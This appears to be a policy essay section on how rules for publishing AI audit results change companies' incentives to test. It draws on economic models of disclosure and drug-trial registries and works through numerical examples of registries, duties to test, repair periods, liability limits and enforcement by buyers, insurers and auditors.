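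In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. The same applies to audits. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have a flawed system, that half of the companies commission an audit, and that flaws are equally common in both halves. The 35 companies that pass publish the result. The other 65 publish nothing, 50 because they never tested and 15 because they found a flaw. Thirty of these 65 systems are flawed, so a logical buyer would estimate a 46% chance that a silent company's system is flawed. A company that found a flaw benefits from staying silent because buyers can't distinguish it from one that never tested.

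Real buyers are often less suspicious than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a chatbot every few years gets little such feedback.

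### How a duty to publish rewards ignorance

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will choose not to test only if disclosure is compulsory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers who know that the seller could easily have tested will assume that silence means a bad result. A seller that hasn't tested can't prove it, so it may as well test and publish. If disclosure is compulsory and every seller complies, buyers can infer from silence that the seller hasn't tested, and they treat its product as average.

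*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. In the model, a duty to publish makes this knowledge less valuable, so fewer companies test. A company that tests can no longer hide a bad result, and buyers no longer suspect a company that doesn't test of hiding one. Among the 100 companies above, buyers would put the chance of a flaw in an untested system at 46% without the duty, but only 30% with it.

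This doesn't settle whether the duty is harmful. The duty gives buyers bad news that companies would otherwise have hidden, while freedom to keep quiet leads to more tests and so more published good news. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger, and they could not find a simple rule for predicting which. They also show that companies are likely to test too little under the duty, because they can't charge customers for the full benefit of better information. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. A test that costs $7 million and is worth $10 million to society would be worth only $5 million to the company, so the company would not run it.

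Companies can also test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that raises a product's value from mere foreknowledge. He concluded that the freedom to keep quiet gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. An audit that leads to a repair makes the system more valuable, but society loses little if a disclosure rule discourages a fifth audit commissioned only to get a certificate.

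### What a registry does to the incentive

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled a drug company whose trial can be positive, negative or inconclusive. In their model, a voluntary registry has no effect because a company that doesn't use it can still publish a success and hide a failure.

A compulsory registry shows which trials took place, but the company can still withhold the results. It also discourages trials, because a company that runs none can now prove it. Suppose doctors think there is a 50% chance that a drug is as good as its rivals, and a trial would settle the question 80% of the time. The trial then has a 40% chance of showing that the drug is as good and raising the doctors' estimate to 100%. Otherwise the company publishes nothing and the estimate falls to about 17%. On average, the estimate stays at 50%.

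If profits rise in proportion to the drug's reputation, the company therefore gains nothing on average from the trial and still has to pay for it. It will run the trial only if a very good reputation is disproportionately profitable. Dahm and colleagues think this is often true of drugs, and cite a study in which the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the total value. It could also be true of AI systems if passing an audit let a company sell to customers it otherwise couldn't, such as hospitals.

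Adding a public results database to the compulsory registry lets readers learn every result, even if posting results is voluntary. A company with an inconclusive result will publish it to avoid being suspected of failure. Only companies with negative results stay silent, so readers can identify them. The disadvantage is again that companies run fewer trials.

For AI audits, this suggests that a registry could achieve much of what a duty to publish would, if readers treated an overdue result as a probable failure. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many readers would not, so the registry should at least make missing results easy to notice.

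Dahm and colleagues prefer a voluntary results database with no registry, provided that readers can correctly predict which companies would run a trial. If a company that everyone expects to test posted nothing, readers would suspect it of hiding bad results, so it has a strong reason to test. To make these predictions, readers would need a good idea of what each trial costs and what the company hopes to gain. Outsiders rarely know this about an AI audit. When readers are less well informed, Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to a compulsory registry with a results database.

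Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) examines a company that can gather evidence repeatedly and report it selectively. If nobody can see how much research the company does, it has to do more to look honest, and it ends up disclosing everything. When the extra research is useful to society, a duty to disclose does harm. Henry also identifies cases in which the company withholds evidence and a duty becomes more attractive. The antidepressant trials, most of whose failures went unpublished, look much more like these cases.

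### Drug trials after the 2017 rule

*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) examines what drug companies did when the United States began requiring them to report trial results for unapproved drugs as well as approved ones in January 2017. It focuses on mid-stage trials, which test whether a drug works in several hundred patients. Reporting improved, especially for failures, but development slowed.

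| Measure, for company trials | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-stage trials with results within two years | 68% | 78% |
| Unsuccessful mid-stage trials with results within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a mid-stage trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| First-stage trials followed by another within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |
| Hospitals and other sites in a cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

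Cunningham and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to companies waiting to learn from their rivals' results. After 2017, a company was less likely to begin a mid-stage trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. This pattern did not appear before the rule. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also began reporting many more results, but their trials slowed much less, so extra paperwork probably does not explain the slowdown.

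Comparing earlier and later trials can't rule out every other cause of the decline. There was already a smaller decline among trials that started in 2015 and 2016, after the government had announced the rule but before it took effect. The COVID-19 pandemic may have delayed some of the later trials, but it can't explain why fewer of the trials that started in 2017 finished within two years.

The finding shows that compulsory disclosure can slow testing, though apparently not because companies feared publishing their own failures. Waiting for rivals' results should be less of a problem with AI audits. Companies can learn from a rival's failed drug that the same biological approach doesn't work, but they learn less about their own chatbot from an audit of someone else's. An attack that breaks one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's, but a developer about to release a model can't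 wait long to find out.

### A company decides whether to test

Suppose an audit costs a company $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw. Publishing a pass would earn the company $3 million, and publishing a flaw would cost it $10 million. Buyers draw no conclusion when a company publishes nothing, so a company that doesn't test neither gains nor loses anything.

If the company can choose whether to publish, it publishes a pass and hides a flaw. Its average gain from testing is 0.7 × $3 million − $1 million = $1.1 million, so it tests. If it must publish whatever it finds, the average becomes 0.7 × $3 million − 0.3 × $10 million − $1 million, a loss of $1.9 million, so it doesn't test.

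This leaves out the company's own interest in finding flaws. If finding a flaw early saves it a later loss of $8 million, testing is worth 0.3 × $8 million = $2.4 million more. The company then gains $0.5 million on average by testing, even though it must publish. But if an undiscovered flaw had only an even chance of coming to light later, the average saving would be $4 million per flaw, and testing would lose the company $0.7 million on average. With these figures, the company tests only if it expects finding a flaw early to save more than about $6.3 million.

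If the duty covers only outside audits, the company can also spend $1 million on a private test and hire an auditor only if the system passes. If the private test predicts the audit perfectly, the average gain is 0.7 × ($3 million − $1 million) − $1 million, or $0.4 million. The company then obeys the duty, but the public sees only passes. A registry would therefore also have to include internal tests that companies use to decide on a release, as proposed earlier. The company might still run an unregistered test in secret, but it would be breaking a rule and its staff would know.

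### Making it worthwhile to test

Lawmakers could change the company's choice by requiring tests, allowing repairs before publication, or limiting lawsuits. The last three rows of this table assume that early discovery saves the company nothing.

| Rule | Average result if it tests | Average result if it doesn't | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice to publish | +$1.1 million | $0 | Tests |
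| Must publish | −$1.9 million | $0 | Doesn't test |
| Must publish; finding a flaw early saves $8 million | +$0.5 million | $0 | Tests |
| Must test and publish; 20% chance of a $15 million fine for not testing | −$1.9 million | −$3 million | Tests |
| Must publish, but may repair first | +$0.2 million | $0 | Tests |
| Must publish; protection from lawsuits halves the cost of a flaw | −$0.4 million | $0 | Doesn't test |

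**A duty to test** answers the objection most directly, because companies can no longer legally avoid learning the results. The EU's rules for large platforms and the Illinois law on advanced AI both combine it with a duty to publish. But the penalty has to be credible. If the chance of the $15 million fine fell to 10%, the average penalty would be $1.5 million and the company would do better to break the law. American drug sponsors had good reason to take that risk, since the FDA had never fined anyone for failing to report results.

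Somebody must also decide what counts as a sufficient test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster. It would be better to require an independent audit and have the auditor choose and register the tests.

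**A repair period** lets the company fix a flaw before the public learns of it. In the table, the repair costs $1 million, and publishing the flaw with its repair costs another $2 million instead of $10 million. Testing then yields 0.7 × $3 million − 0.3 × $3 million − $1 million = $0.2 million. The report must include the original failure as well as the retest. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would stop the company from postponing publication indefinitely by calling the repair unfinished. If the flaw could seriously hurt someone before then, the company should warn its customers or switch off the affected feature immediately.

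**Limits on liability** can encourage or discourage testing. Suppose half the $10 million cost of publishing a flaw comes from lawsuits that use the audit as evidence. A law barring that use would reduce the cost to $5 million. In this example, the company still wouldn't test, and people the system had harmed might lose their best evidence. A cap on compensation for the harm itself could discourage testing. A company that tests because early discovery saves it $8 million would stop if the cap reduced that saving to $5 million.

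In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same result if the company must compensate customers for all harm, whether or not it was careless, because customers then no longer need to worry about the risk. The company still has a reason to test, because it needs to know how much compensation it will owe. A company liable only for carelessness takes the required care and owes nothing when harm occurs, so it has the same reasons to hide bad news as a company with no liability.

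The solution also works only if victims can identify the cause of the harm and the company can afford to pay. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may never learn why, and a small developer could not compensate everyone hurt in a major cyberattack. Disclosure also has value that compensation can't replace, since a user who knows a chatbot is unreliable on drug doses can look them up elsewhere.

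Grossman suggests a private alternative for products whose quality is hard to describe or verify. The seller can offer a warranty against an observable failure, such as a car breaking down, and buyers can be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. The maker of a billing chatbot could promise to refund every overcharge. Such warranties work for frequent, measurable failures but do little about rare catastrophes or harm to people who aren't customers.

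### Who has something to refuse?

The medical journals enforced registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, which companies wanted published. Cunningham and colleagues report that new registrations settled at about 220 a week in 2006 and 2007, up from 30 before the journals' rule. An enforcer for AI audits likewise needs something valuable to withhold, a condition that companies know about before they see their results, and an easy way to check compliance.

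Refusing contracts to companies that have no registered and published audit can also stop them from avoiding tests to stay ignorant of the results. Suppose the company in the example would lose a $5 million contract without such an audit. It would then choose to test, because it loses $1.9 million on average by testing, which is less than the $5 million it would lose by not testing.

Public buyers seem best placed to enforce disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want their audit requirements to be especially strong for systems used in fields such as health and defence. A purchasing official could ask for a registry number as easily as a journal editor does, then check that no earlier audits of the system are overdue. The rule must require at least one audit, because otherwise a company could comply by never commissioning any. A single agency that depends on one developer's model can't credibly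 refuse to buy it, so agencies should adopt the condition together, as the 11 journals did. They should also announce it well before it applies, because companies can't register audits that are already over.

Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it. Some have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly. They also want governments to buy from advanced AI developers only if the developers have explicit cover for AI-related risks. An insurer could then ask for a company's complete registry record before setting a price. However, the insurer can read the reports privately and gains little from making them public. Insurance can also make the company less careful. If a policy would pay the later loss of $8 million, finding the flaw early saves the insurer money rather than the company, so the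 company stops testing unless the audit reduces its premium.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state can compel testimony under oath and demand documents, with criminal penalties for refusal. No buyer or insurer has this power, which lets a regulator discover an audit that a company never registered. Their model of compulsory disclosure depends on this power, because it assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out what a company knows. A regulator can also withhold approval from products that need it, and for other products it can refuse to accept an unregistered audit as evidence that the company was careful.

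Auditors may be easier to control than their clients. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors of advanced AI and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. That body could forbid accredited auditors to begin work without a registry number. An auditor with many clients would have little reason to risk its whole business for one of them. A company could still hire an unaccredited firm, so the rule would work only if buyers rejected unaccredited audits.

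Investors and research conferences have less influence. An investor could make registration a condition of funding, but a published failure could reduce the value of the investment, so the investor might prefer to receive the results in confidence. Conferences could copy the journals and reject papers about unregistered commissioned audits. This would matter to evaluators and company researchers who want to publish, but not to a company that wants an audit only to reassure its customers.

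### Small companies

An audit of a small company's system may cost almost as much as an audit of a large company's, while the benefits depend on sales. Suppose a company one-tenth the size of the one in the example would earn $0.3 million from a published pass and lose $1 million from a published flaw, but would still pay $1 million for the audit. By testing, it would lose $0.79 million on average if it could hide a flaw and $1.09 million if it had to publish. The price of the audit therefore deters it much more than the duty to publish does.

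A general duty to test could therefore drive small companies out of the market. Guha and colleagues warn that some proposals for AI regulation could favour powerful incumbents and reduce competition, even if they serve legitimate public aims. Illinois avoids much of this problem by applying its audit duty only to large developers. But size is a poor guide to risk in some fields, such as hiring, where a small firm's tool can discriminate against thousands of applicants.

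Registration requires only a form and an audit plan that a competent auditor would write anyway, so lawmakers could require every company to register the audits it commissions, but require only large or high-risk companies to commission them. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model could rely on the published audit of that model and test only what it has added, such as its own instructions and search tool.

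A public buyer that requires an audit could also pay for it after choosing a preferred bidder. Small suppliers could then compete without each spending $1 million on an audit for a contract they might not win. The buyer would choose the auditor and own the report, so the supplier could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold a bad result.
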